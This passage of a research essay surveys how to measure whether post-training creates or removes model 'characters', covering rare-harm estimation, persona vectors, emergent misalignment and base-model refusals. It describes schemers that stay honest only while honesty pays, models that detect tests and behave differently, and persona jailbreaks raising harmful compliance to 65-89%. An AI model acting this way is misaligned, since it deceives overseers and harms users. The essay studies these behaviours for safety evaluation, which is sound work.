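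In a real conversation, a language model usually carries only text from one turn to the next, so something in that text has to sustain B's bad character. An ordinary mistake can have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models tend to repeat mistakes that the user has left uncorrected, and that performance usually gets steadily worse as the bad context grows. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help. Nearly all responses were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation.

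A run of bad answers may therefore come from one concession that made the next more likely. The run would look more like evidence of a character if the model, after lying about a refund, also became deceptive on unrelated subjects.

Even a large number of harmful answers across many subjects doesn't identify a character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful example and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. The model trained on bad legal advice gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions, and the models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice did so for 87% to 93%.

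The team then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of trials. The legal model never did, and it tended to reject its own harmful answers as ones it was unlikely to write. A model's description of itself may be wrong, but models with nearly the same count of harmful answers differed in something the count did not measure.

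A model's written reasoning sometimes provides further evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that researchers rewarded for insecure code. In its reasoning, this version sometimes invoked a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. That is evidence of something like Model B that the final answer alone would not have supplied.

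### What a test of disposition needs

Testing a model in new situations tells us more about its disposition than sampling more responses to the same prompt. On the everyday dilemmas that Taubenfeld and colleagues used, a model's 20 responses to the same dilemma agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average, even where human annotators split evenly, so later responses add little to the first. Changing the prompt can matter far more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but the rate for one prompt is still a poor guide to how the model treats the same request when other people word it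 differently.

The test also has to last long enough for a character to change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several domains, and measures how far the model's internal activations moved from its usual assistant persona. The activations stayed close to that persona during coding and writing but drifted much further in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness, although the simulated user was not trying to break the model's safeguards. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

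Tests that score only a model's first reply miss changes that appear later in the conversation. The *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) benchmark includes 229 conversations between people and chatbots in which the first reply met the benchmark's standards but a later reply, within five turns, violated them.

Consistency is hard to measure. *SPASM* (2026) describes a way to track it without disturbing the conversation. Before each turn, the tester puts a fixed set of questions to the same model in a separate call, with the same history, and compares the answers with those from the start. But answers can also agree because a model tends to favour one end of the scale. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, this tendency accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between 56 models on a 300-item personality test, compared with 9% to 16% between people.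 Agreement with some items indicates a trait and agreement with others its opposite, yet five models gave the same number for every item.

Consistent answers are therefore evidence of a trait only if the trait and the habit would lead to different answers to the questions. The answers should also match what the model does. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour on tasks that test risk-taking, social bias, honesty and deference to the user's opinion, and finds that the two often don't match.

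Finally, a tester has to vary the incentives, because a sincere helper and a schemer can behave alike as long as honesty is to the schemer's advantage. To tell them apart, the tester needs cases in which a lie would please the user, finish the task or escape notice. Cases in which a lie would seem to escape notice are difficult to arrange because models sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

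Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional safety tests. The method makes the situations realistic, but the tester has to accept whatever incentives the conversations contain.

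### Estimating rare harmful outputs

Ordinary testing can't measure a failure rate of one in a million, but users will still encounter such failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, they would occur about 2,500 times a day.

As with unsolved mathematics problems, finding no failures in a sample only sets an upper limit on the true rate. The usual estimate of pass@k doesn't reflect this, because its estimated standard error is then zero, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use an interval that avoids this false precision. If n independent answers to a prompt are all harmless, then at 99%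 confidence the rate of harmful answers is at most

1 − 0.005^(1/n).

For n = 10,000 this is about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

They also calculate a lower limit on the rate of harmful answers. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so one can search for harmful answers by any method and add up the probabilities of the different ones found. If the judge labels them correctly, the total can't exceed the true rate.

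Most of the other methods try to estimate the rate itself with fewer samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models for which they could check the estimates against about four billion random inputs. Their best results came from *importance sampling*, which means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues applied the idea to harmful answers. They generated n answers with a deliberately less safe version of the model and calculated

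estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the harmful answers y.

Here p(y) is the probability of the answer y under the model being tested, and q(y) is its probability under the less safe version. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, the less safe version does so once in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the less safe version. Then 500 samples from the less safe version contain about 50 harmful answers. Each is weighted by p(y)/q(y), which is 1/1,000, so the estimated rate for the tested model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

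In their experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and false statements, using 20 leading questions for each. The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. The main danger is that the estimate can be much too low if the less safe version seldom produces some kind of harm that the tested model does.

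Liu and colleagues start many answers at once, pause at intervals, and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, without using a second model. They copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting each answer's weight so that the total probability stays correct. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Averaged over 40 runs, estimates from the best versions of the method came within 1% to 4% of the reference rate, while the method of Angell and colleagues was off by 35%.

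That comparison is imprecise because the reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, which gives it an uncertainty of nearly 30%. Estimates from separate runs also varied by more than the rate itself, and the best version needed only about half as many samples as direct sampling. The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, they could reuse the old samples with errors of 1% to 2% for the better versions, but the two methods that favour the original kind of harm missed about 60% of the new total. This matters for character because people are likely to revise their definitions after reading the transcripts.

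Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to make the event common, then corrected for the change as in importance sampling. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used over 800 times less computing than direct sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. But for the more common events, the method used more computing than direct sampling. Most of the events also required only that one particular token appear in an output of at most 50 tokens. When the event required three tokens, the saving was at most 35-fold, and a character is far harder to specify than three tokens.

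All these methods except Wu and Hilton's fix the prompt and vary the answer. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead vary the prompt and have the model always choose its most likely next token, so each prompt has only one answer. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured only overlong and repetitive output and warn that their rates don't describe ordinary use.

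The OpenAI team's study came closest to ordinary use. Across about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misconduct, its predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates. The worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2. For new kinds of misconduct, the team set its detection threshold at about three in 100,000.

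These estimates show that a model can still produce harmful output after safety training, and roughly how often it does. They reveal little about character because they mostly measure one answer at a time. A rate of one in 10,000 could come from isolated slips, as in Model A, or from a character that persists throughout one conversation in 10,000. An older model wrote all the earlier replies in the OpenAI test, so the method might miss Model B's character if that character builds on its own earlier replies.

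Angell and colleagues outline, but have not yet tested, an extension to whole conversations with a simulated user. In principle, it could estimate how much more likely a second bad answer is after a first, which is the quantity that differs between the two models.

### Scoring a whole conversation as one task

Someone defending the comparison with reasoning can reply that one attempt should be a whole conversation rather than a single answer, with a judge deciding whether the model kept up a particular character throughout. Li and colleagues already grade long interactions this way, counting an attempt at a task as a pass only if it passes every check.

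Defining success as a bad answer at each of 20 turns would solve the problem of the two models. Model B does this in 1% of conversations, so a tester who runs 100 conversations has a 63% chance of seeing it. Model A does it with probability 10^−40. "At least one in k" is the right measure here because the tester wants to know whether the model can sustain the character at all. The crossover found in reasoning could then have a counterpart in character, where a trained model sustains the bad character less often than its base model but still does so given enough attempts.

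Judging is still a problem, because a program can check a refund against the company's records, but there is no comparable check for sincerity over 20 turns. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could cause harm that a judge fails to detect. A scheming model would also pass if it saw no advantage in misbehaving during the conversation, however long it lasted. And if the simulated user always follows the same script, a hundred attempts still test only one situation.

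The length of the attempt is arbitrary too, because a character, unlike a proof, has no natural point at which it is complete. A model that stays in character for 20 turns may not do so for 100. In a sample of the long adversarial conversations that continued to depth 101, the share of safe responses kept falling.

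## How one could measure whether a base model contains a character

The claim that training only reorders a model's characters depends on being able to list the characters the base model already had. In mathematics, researchers can find out which problems a base model can solve by sampling its answers repeatedly. For characters, they could use at least five measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

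### Counting how often a character appears

The simplest measure is to sample text with almost no prompt and count how often the character appears. Kwon and Zou did this for topics in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026). They gave 16 post-trained models short openings such as "Actually," without the usual chat formatting, drew 256,000 samples in total, and had another model label each sample's topic. For characters, a judge would label who seems to be speaking, and the result would be the character's share of the samples.

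The GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of their samples, less than any other family tested, but Kwon and Zou note that these models don't necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. Likewise, a character could be just as rare in free samples and still appear whenever the model is prompted for it.

A large share of samples that show the character can also mislead. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models may have trained on the output of other language models. A helpful voice in the free samples of such a model may be copied from an earlier assistant. In that case the base model contains the character, but the character came from the earlier assistant's post-training.

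Prompting for the character avoids the problem of scarcity. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested five unwanted personas, including a sycophantic one and an evil one, in six models that already followed instructions. For each persona, they combined 50 questions with five differently worded instructions to adopt that persona. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of the persona) to 4 (dominant). When told to be sycophantic, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.9.

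They call a persona *inaccessible* if its expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at or below a chosen tolerance for every instruction that requests the persona and every question that gives it a chance to appear. By this definition, one prompt that reliably elicits the persona is enough to show that the model contains it.

A low score may reflect a failure other than a missing character. Base models often don't follow an instruction to play a role, whatever characters they have learned. A model can also score low because it is damaged. After one attempt to erase the impolite persona from Llama, the model scored 74 out of 100 for forgetting it, but its writing had collapsed and the judge could assess only 19 of the 250 answers.

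### Scoring the trained model's answers under the base model

Another approach is to take an answer from the trained model and measure how likely the base model was to produce each token, given the tokens before it. Yue and colleagues averaged these likelihoods as perplexity for answers to mathematics problems. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) ranks each token among the base model's predictions and reports the share of tokens that fall outside the top three. *The Imitation Game* (2026) uses the same cut-off for reasoning models and finds that GRPO changes a model's predictions much less than supervised fine-tuning does. A low share of such "shifted" tokens would be evidence that the base model already contained the character.

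This measure can mislead because the replay gives the base model the character's own words. Like perplexity, it can therefore miss a single decisive token. A base model that would almost always write a phishing email can still predict the rest of a refusal well once the refusal has begun.

The opposite error is also possible, because a character can survive when particular answers become unlikely. Li and colleagues trained a model to make a set of its own rude answers less likely. The part at the end of each reference answer that the model still predicted correctly fell from 22% of the answer's length to 4%. But the score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5 to 9 out of 100, because the model kept being rude in different words.

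*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the average log-probability of a misaligned answer with that of an aligned answer to the same question. It states that this doesn't directly estimate how often a model misbehaves, so it also samples answers to estimate that.

### Looking for an internal direction

Researchers can also look for a persona vector, which they compute by averaging the model's activations over text that shows a trait and subtracting the average over text that doesn't. The vector works if adding it to the model's activations strengthens the trait in the model's output. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* finds working vectors within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, so by this standard a base model can acquire characters very early.

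But finding a direction for a trait doesn't show that the model contains a character with that trait. A model needs some representation of cruelty to predict how a victim describes a cruel employer, even if it never writes as the employer. The trait may also belong to a different character from the one the tester has in mind. *The Assistant Axis* took the direction that marks the assistant in two post-trained models and added it to the corresponding base models, which then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The direction's association with being an AI seems to come from post-training.

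### Persona collapse

The remaining measure concerns a whole population of characters. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight post-trained models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each of 1,144 invented people. They described each person by 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each set of answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, where similar sets lie close together. The answers of 2,058 real Americans served as the reference.

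Around each real person, the team drew a neighbourhood that reaches as far as that person's k-th nearest neighbour among the other real people. (This k has nothing to do with the k in pass@k.) They define

coverage = human neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated persona / all human neighbourhoods.

This measure has the same form as coverage in mathematics, with neighbourhoods in place of problems and a nearby persona in place of a correct answer. As with correct answers to a problem, one persona in a neighbourhood counts as much as fifty.

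In an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, a population that lies along a single line reaches a coverage of 0.89. The line can pass through most of the neighbourhoods because they have some width, but people on a line differ in only one way. If a model made every warm person bold and every cold person timid, its population could pass near many real people without including anyone both warm and timid.

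They therefore added two measures. *Uniformity* shows whether the personas spread out or bunch together. It compares the distance from random points in the space to the nearest persona with the distance from personas to their nearest neighbours:

H = sum of distances from random points / (sum of distances from random points + sum of distances from personas).

If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. If they form tight clusters, the distances between personas shrink and H approaches 1. If they are spaced evenly, as on a grid, H moves towards 0.

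*Complexity* estimates the number of directions in which neighbouring personas vary. On a line, doubling the distance from a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a plane the number roughly quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of about 2^d. The measure estimates d from the distances, so the population on a line would score about 1.

| Model | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
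|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Qwen3-4B has the best coverage but only half the complexity of real people. MiniMax-M2-Her would look best on the other two measures, but nearly all its personas lie outside the region where real people are. When it introduced itself three times as the same person, the three texts differed in style almost as much as introductions by different people, so its variety is mostly noise.

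Training Llama-3.1-8B further on role-play, which produced CoSER-Llama-8B, reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 didn't help much, and every model remained far below the human reference.

The results depend heavily on the test. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality items, but on 131 moral dilemmas its answers had the highest complexity of any model. A coverage score therefore applies only to the questionnaire used, and a model that misses part of the human range on one test may cover it on another. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a persona, so the study can't show how much of the collapse was already present after pretraining.

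### Central and peripheral human responses

The human score of 1.00 in the table is guaranteed by construction, because every neighbourhood is large enough to include another person from the same sample. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) uses a fairer comparison. It measures how much of one human sample a second human sample of equal size reaches, then how much a model reaches with the same number of attempts.

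One study collected uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and short passages of Harry Potter fan fiction from people and language models. Software turned each response into a point, and a human response counted as covered if a model's response fell within a fixed distance of it. At the higher of two temperatures, five instruction-tuned models covered 50% to 55% of the human responses on average, while a second human sample covered about 89%. More than 90% of the models' responses were close to some human response, so the models mostly stayed within a narrower part of the human range.

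Both models and people reached typical responses more easily than unusual ones, but the gap between them was wider for unusual responses on all three tasks. In the fan fiction, the human passages that the best-performing model missed were more fragmentary and more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books. This is partly because the human passages were excerpts, while the models wrote complete stories.

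If characters follow the same pattern, a sample from a model will miss the unusual ones first. Many of the characters that worry developers are unusual, so their absence from a sample would be weak evidence that the model can't produce them.

The percentages also depend on how close a model's response must be to count as a match. On the rope task, the models reached a fifth as much as people did when the allowed distance was small and three fifths when it was large. In a check by two people and two judge models, 77% of the covered rope uses were clearly similar to the model's nearest response. For the fan fiction, only 32% of covered passages described clearly similar events.

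Base models may have a wider range. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had base models write the next message in Reddit threads and chatbot conversations. The larger models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means a set of texts is indistinguishable from human ones. But a character who speaks once in 10,000 messages would hardly affect this score.

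### What the prompt and the judge contribute

A base model has no default speaker, because the document it continues determines who is likely to be talking. *Are base models aligned by default?*, a small informal experiment on five Qwen3 base models, illustrates this. Each prompt described an improper request to an AI and ended with "I would choose to". The experiment compared the probability of verbs such as "refuse" with that of verbs such as "help" or "write" among the 20 most likely next tokens. Other versions of the prompt began the last sentence with "As a moral person" or "As an immoral person".

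| Base model | Refusing verbs as a share of counted verbs, no character given | Gap between moral and immoral versions (points) | Counted verbs as a share of the top-20 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4% | 4 | 24% |
| 1.7B | 37% | 50 | 25% |
| 4B | 55% | 75 | 19% |
| 8B | 67% | 84 | 14% |
| 14B | 76% | 81 | 20% |

The larger models leaned towards refusing when given no character, but adding "As an immoral person" could reverse this. For a request to write a phishing email, the 14B model's share of refusing verbs was 88% with no character, 93% for a moral person and 6% for an immoral one. It is hard to say which of these results describes the character that the base model "contains".

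The last column gives reason to distrust the first. On a request to disguise a plagiarised article, the 14B model's share of refusing verbs was 100%, but the counted verbs made up only 1% of the top-20 probability. Most of the rest went to colons and underscores, as in a worksheet with blanks to fill in. On a request about identity theft, the most likely verb was "report", which was not on the list of counted verbs.

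*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) guards against this problem. Shapira and colleagues measured how well pairs of models predict people's choices in bargaining and similar games, and excluded a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices. All five Qwen3 models would fail that test. To help models meet the 80% threshold, they ended each prompt with the start of a structured answer. When they removed this structure, base models gave the choices very little probability.

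A fuller prompt has a different problem, because it may supply the trait that the tester is looking for. The profiles in the persona-collapse study included levels of five personality traits, and the questionnaire measured the same five traits. Qwen3-32B's answers followed the assigned levels closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the model exaggerated the differences between them. Simulated people assigned "high" and "low" levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average, whereas groups of real people usually differ by less than half of one.

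Kang and colleagues saw something similar when models played a traveller with a private list of wishes. A human and a base model both gave a short, polite reply when asked how they were, while an instruction-tuned model recited items from the list. Their alternative is to show the model a few lines written by a particular person, without a description of that person. The tester can then look for traits that the lines don't mention.

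The result also depends on the judge and the threshold chosen for success. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* counts an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence, and slightly different thresholds would give a different rate. Taking the best of many samples magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly detects the character in 1% of harmless answers, a model that never produces the character will still be credited with at least one success in 256 samples 92% of the time.

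Finally, characters have no agreed boundaries. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, so differences in tone don't make two personas. The way the speaker's behaviour depends on the situation has to stay constant. This is a better guide than a list of adjectives, but it doesn't settle whether a liar who never lies to children is a separate character from one who lies to everyone. A tester who draws finer distinctions will find more characters in the base model and more of them missing after training.

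### A disposition counterpart of pass@k

Given these problems, one could treat a whole transcript as one attempt and count it as a success if the model behaves in character across situations that the prompt doesn't mention. The target could be, for example, a charming swindler.

1. **Define the character before sampling.** A written card states that the swindler lies when a lie pays and nobody can check, and otherwise tells the truth. It also states what doesn't count, such as rudeness or merely discussing fraud.
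2. **Prepare three sets of 100 openings.** *Neutral* openings, such as the start of an interview or a forum thread, give no hint of the character. *Example* openings add a few lines by a swindler on an unrelated subject. *Description* openings state the traits.
3. **Run each attempt through 20 situations.** In half of them a lie would pay and go unnoticed, and in the other half it wouldn't. The tester writes the other speaker's lines and stops the model after each turn. The attempt succeeds if the text is coherent and the model acts as the card predicts at least 18 times.
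4. **Make 256 attempts per opening.** The number of successes gives an estimate for each opening by the same formula as for pass@k. The average over a set of openings could be called reach@k.
5. **Repeat this for the base model and after each stage of post-training.** All models get the same plain-text transcripts, and the trained models also get a version in their usual chat format.

Testing more situations reduces false alarms. A model that lies at random half the time would match the character in at least nine of ten situations in about 1% of attempts, so it would almost certainly pass at least once in 256 attempts. It would match the character in at least 18 of 20 situations in only 0.02% of attempts, so its chance of passing at least once in 256 would be about 5%. People should still read the successful transcripts, because a judge may make the same mistake every time.

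The tester also has to report where the openings came from, because Eshra and colleagues find that the estimated probability of a behaviour varies substantially with the source of the prompts. Software can help make the openings more varied. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) divided a space of persona descriptions into 1,024 cells. An existing collection of descriptions covered 62% of the cells, and a generator designed to fill empty cells covered 97%. Moon, Cho and colleagues caution that varied prompts may not produce equally varied responses.

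Two control characters would make the results easier to interpret. One should be so odd that the pretraining text is unlikely to contain it, such as a person who lies only to people whose names begin with a vowel. If description openings produce this character as readily as the swindler, they show that the model can follow a description but provide little evidence about what it learned in pretraining.

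The other control should be harmless and about as common in the base model as the swindler. Post-training can make many characters harder to sample, not just the swindler. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) finds that instruction tuning generally makes models worse at adapting to varied examples in the prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Yet it could accurately describe several target distributions it was given. If post-training reduces the harmless character's frequency as much as the swindler's, the cause is probably a general loss of variety.

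Suppose the swindler succeeds in 5% of the base model's attempts and 0.5% of the trained model's, on every opening. Reach@1 is then 5% and 0.5%, while reach@256 is nearly 100% and 72%. The trained model's score rises from a tenth of the base model's to almost three quarters of it, as we would expect if training only reordered the base model's outputs. If the trained model instead fails all 25,600 attempts in a set, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate on those openings is below about 0.012%.

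| Result | How it bears on mere reordering |
|---|---|
| The trained model produces the swindler less often, catches up at large k, and its swindler behaves like the base model's in further situations | Supports it |
| The swindler disappears in all three sets of openings, while the harmless control remains as common as before | Counts against "nothing is removed", within this number of samples |
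| The trained model sustains a character that the base model never produces from any opening | Counts against "nothing new appears", within this number of samples |
| Both models produce the swindler, but only the trained model's version confesses when questioned | Counts against "only the ranking changes" |
| The swindler appears only with description openings, and no more often than the invented character | Leaves the question open |

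## Comparing models before and after post-training

Several teams have compared a base model with the assistant trained from it, looking at internal activations, answers or both. None ran anything like the swindler test on a character, but their results are still evidence for or against the three conclusions: that post-training adds nothing new, that it removes nothing, and that it changes only the ranking of characters.

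### Persona vectors from pretraining to the assistant

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from many points along the way. The traits are sycophancy, impoliteness, humor and evil (wanting to harm or manipulate people).

Base models don't reliably obey an instruction to be evil, so the researchers wrote pairs of descriptions of a man called Alex, one in which he sets out to cause suffering and one in which he wants to help everyone around him. Each description leads into an unfinished sentence, such as one about Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and the model completes it. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both. The persona vector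 v is the usual difference in average activations, taken between the evil and the kind completions at one layer of the network.

To steer a model, they added the vector to its activations as it wrote:

new activation = old activation + c × μ × v / |v|.

Here |v| is the length of v and μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so c = 0.5 makes the added vector half as long as a typical activation. The steered model then continued 20 neutral prompts ten times each. The effect is the rise in the judge's average trait score.

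The first working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. They may form earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherently. At a slightly later checkpoint, the model had to say how Alex would deal with business competitors. It wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, but when steered with the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Humour developed much more slowly and was still weak at the end of pretraining.

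Any large steering vector might disturb a model, so the researchers tried two controls of the same size, a random direction and a vector made from the same completions with the labels "evil" and "kind" randomly swapped. The real vectors had effects three to ten times larger than either control. Even so, steering made only some of the text evil. At the end of pretraining, the standard evil vector raised the average score by 12.8 points from a baseline of 1.6.

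Vectors from the base model, including very early ones, also steered the final assistant. SFT weakened only the impolite vector, perhaps because the example answers were polite. The evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their effect during DPO, which used preferences against harmful content. RLVR, the stage that most pass@k experiments study, reduced the effects only slightly further, so we can learn little from RLVR results about how post-training suppresses these traits.

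The study is good evidence for a limited version of "nothing new", because directions for these traits existed long before post-training. It is weaker evidence for "nothing is removed". The researchers inserted the vector by hand, which shows that the trained model can still produce evil text when the vector is added, but not that any prompt would lead it to do so. The result also varied between models. In Apertus-8B, evil vectors extracted during the first 13 trillion of 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the final assistant.

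### The Assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* starts from the trained assistant and looks for its origins. The researchers told three post-trained models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each role 240 questions under five differently worded instructions. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers that stayed in character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

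In all three models, the main direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. The team defined the Assistant axis as

average activation as the default assistant − average over the role vectors.

Repeating the analysis on the base model of Gemma 2 27B gave nearly identical main directions. However, the base model only read answers that the post-trained version had written. The result shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of character, which is easier than writing them.

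Steering the base models comes closer to testing how they write, because they have to produce the speaker themselves. When they completed phrases such as "My job is to", adding the axis made them describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often.

The assistant's helpfulness therefore has precursors in pretraining, which supports the claim that post-training adds nothing new for that trait. The claim that post-training only changes the ranking of existing characters fits less well, because the researchers describe the assistant as an amalgamation of many character types. Ranking a consultant, a coach or an AI higher would not produce a blend of all three.

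Their test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, bears on whether post-training removes characters. The three post-trained models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly, and 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt first assigned them a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist. So characters who would answer such questions were still easy to elicit after post-training. But the prompts describe the persona, so the models may have built it from the description rather than recovered one they learned in pretraining.

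### The "toxic persona" feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* examines versions of GPT-4o that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active. The feature they call "toxic persona" controlled the harmful behaviour most strongly. Strengthening it made the behaviour more common, and suppressing it made the behaviour rarer. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

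In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation that played a similar role in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought them nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

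GPT-4o had been through safety training before it was trained on the bad examples, yet the feature was still present and the later training strengthened it. This is evidence against removal, at least of features, and it suggests that the later harmful behaviour was not wholly new. But a feature that is active on a villain's words may help the model recognise villains as well as write them. A link between a feature and a document also doesn't prove that such documents produced the feature.

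### Why a direction is less than a character

All three lines of work show that a model can represent a trait before post-training, but not that it already had a whole character. A direction for dishonesty, for instance, doesn't specify when a swindler would lie and when he would be honest.

The persona-vector tests were too short to reveal such a pattern, because the researchers limited each completion to 64 tokens, or two or three sentences. They also extracted separate evil vectors from dialogues, stories and descriptions of Alex. The cosine similarity between these vectors was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each vector made the other kinds of text more evil, but not in the same way. For example, the dialogue vector rarely led to sadism in OLMo-3. "Evil" in these experiments is therefore a family of tendencies, and the researchers say that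 their analysis stays at the level of traits.

A model can also represent something without using it in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on simple judgments, such as whether a statement is true. Some statements contained a negation. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

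Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock measured their sensitivity as d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of the two kinds of text. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average across the model families, although probes still separated the texts well. In a further experiment, adding 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages, but led it to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones. The information that probes could read from the texts themselves hardly changed.

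The same gap could exist for cruelty, which, unlike truth and authorship, is a character trait. Later training could connect a base model's representation of cruelty to the model's own conduct. The disposition would then be new, even though a probe or a persona vector would have found that representation in the base model.

The same caution applies to *Whether, Not Which*, which found that base and instruction-tuned models register emotion equally well. A model's ability to recognize grief in a scene doesn't show how it would treat a grieving user.

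### Refusals in base models

Refusing a harmful request is conduct, so it avoids part of this problem. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

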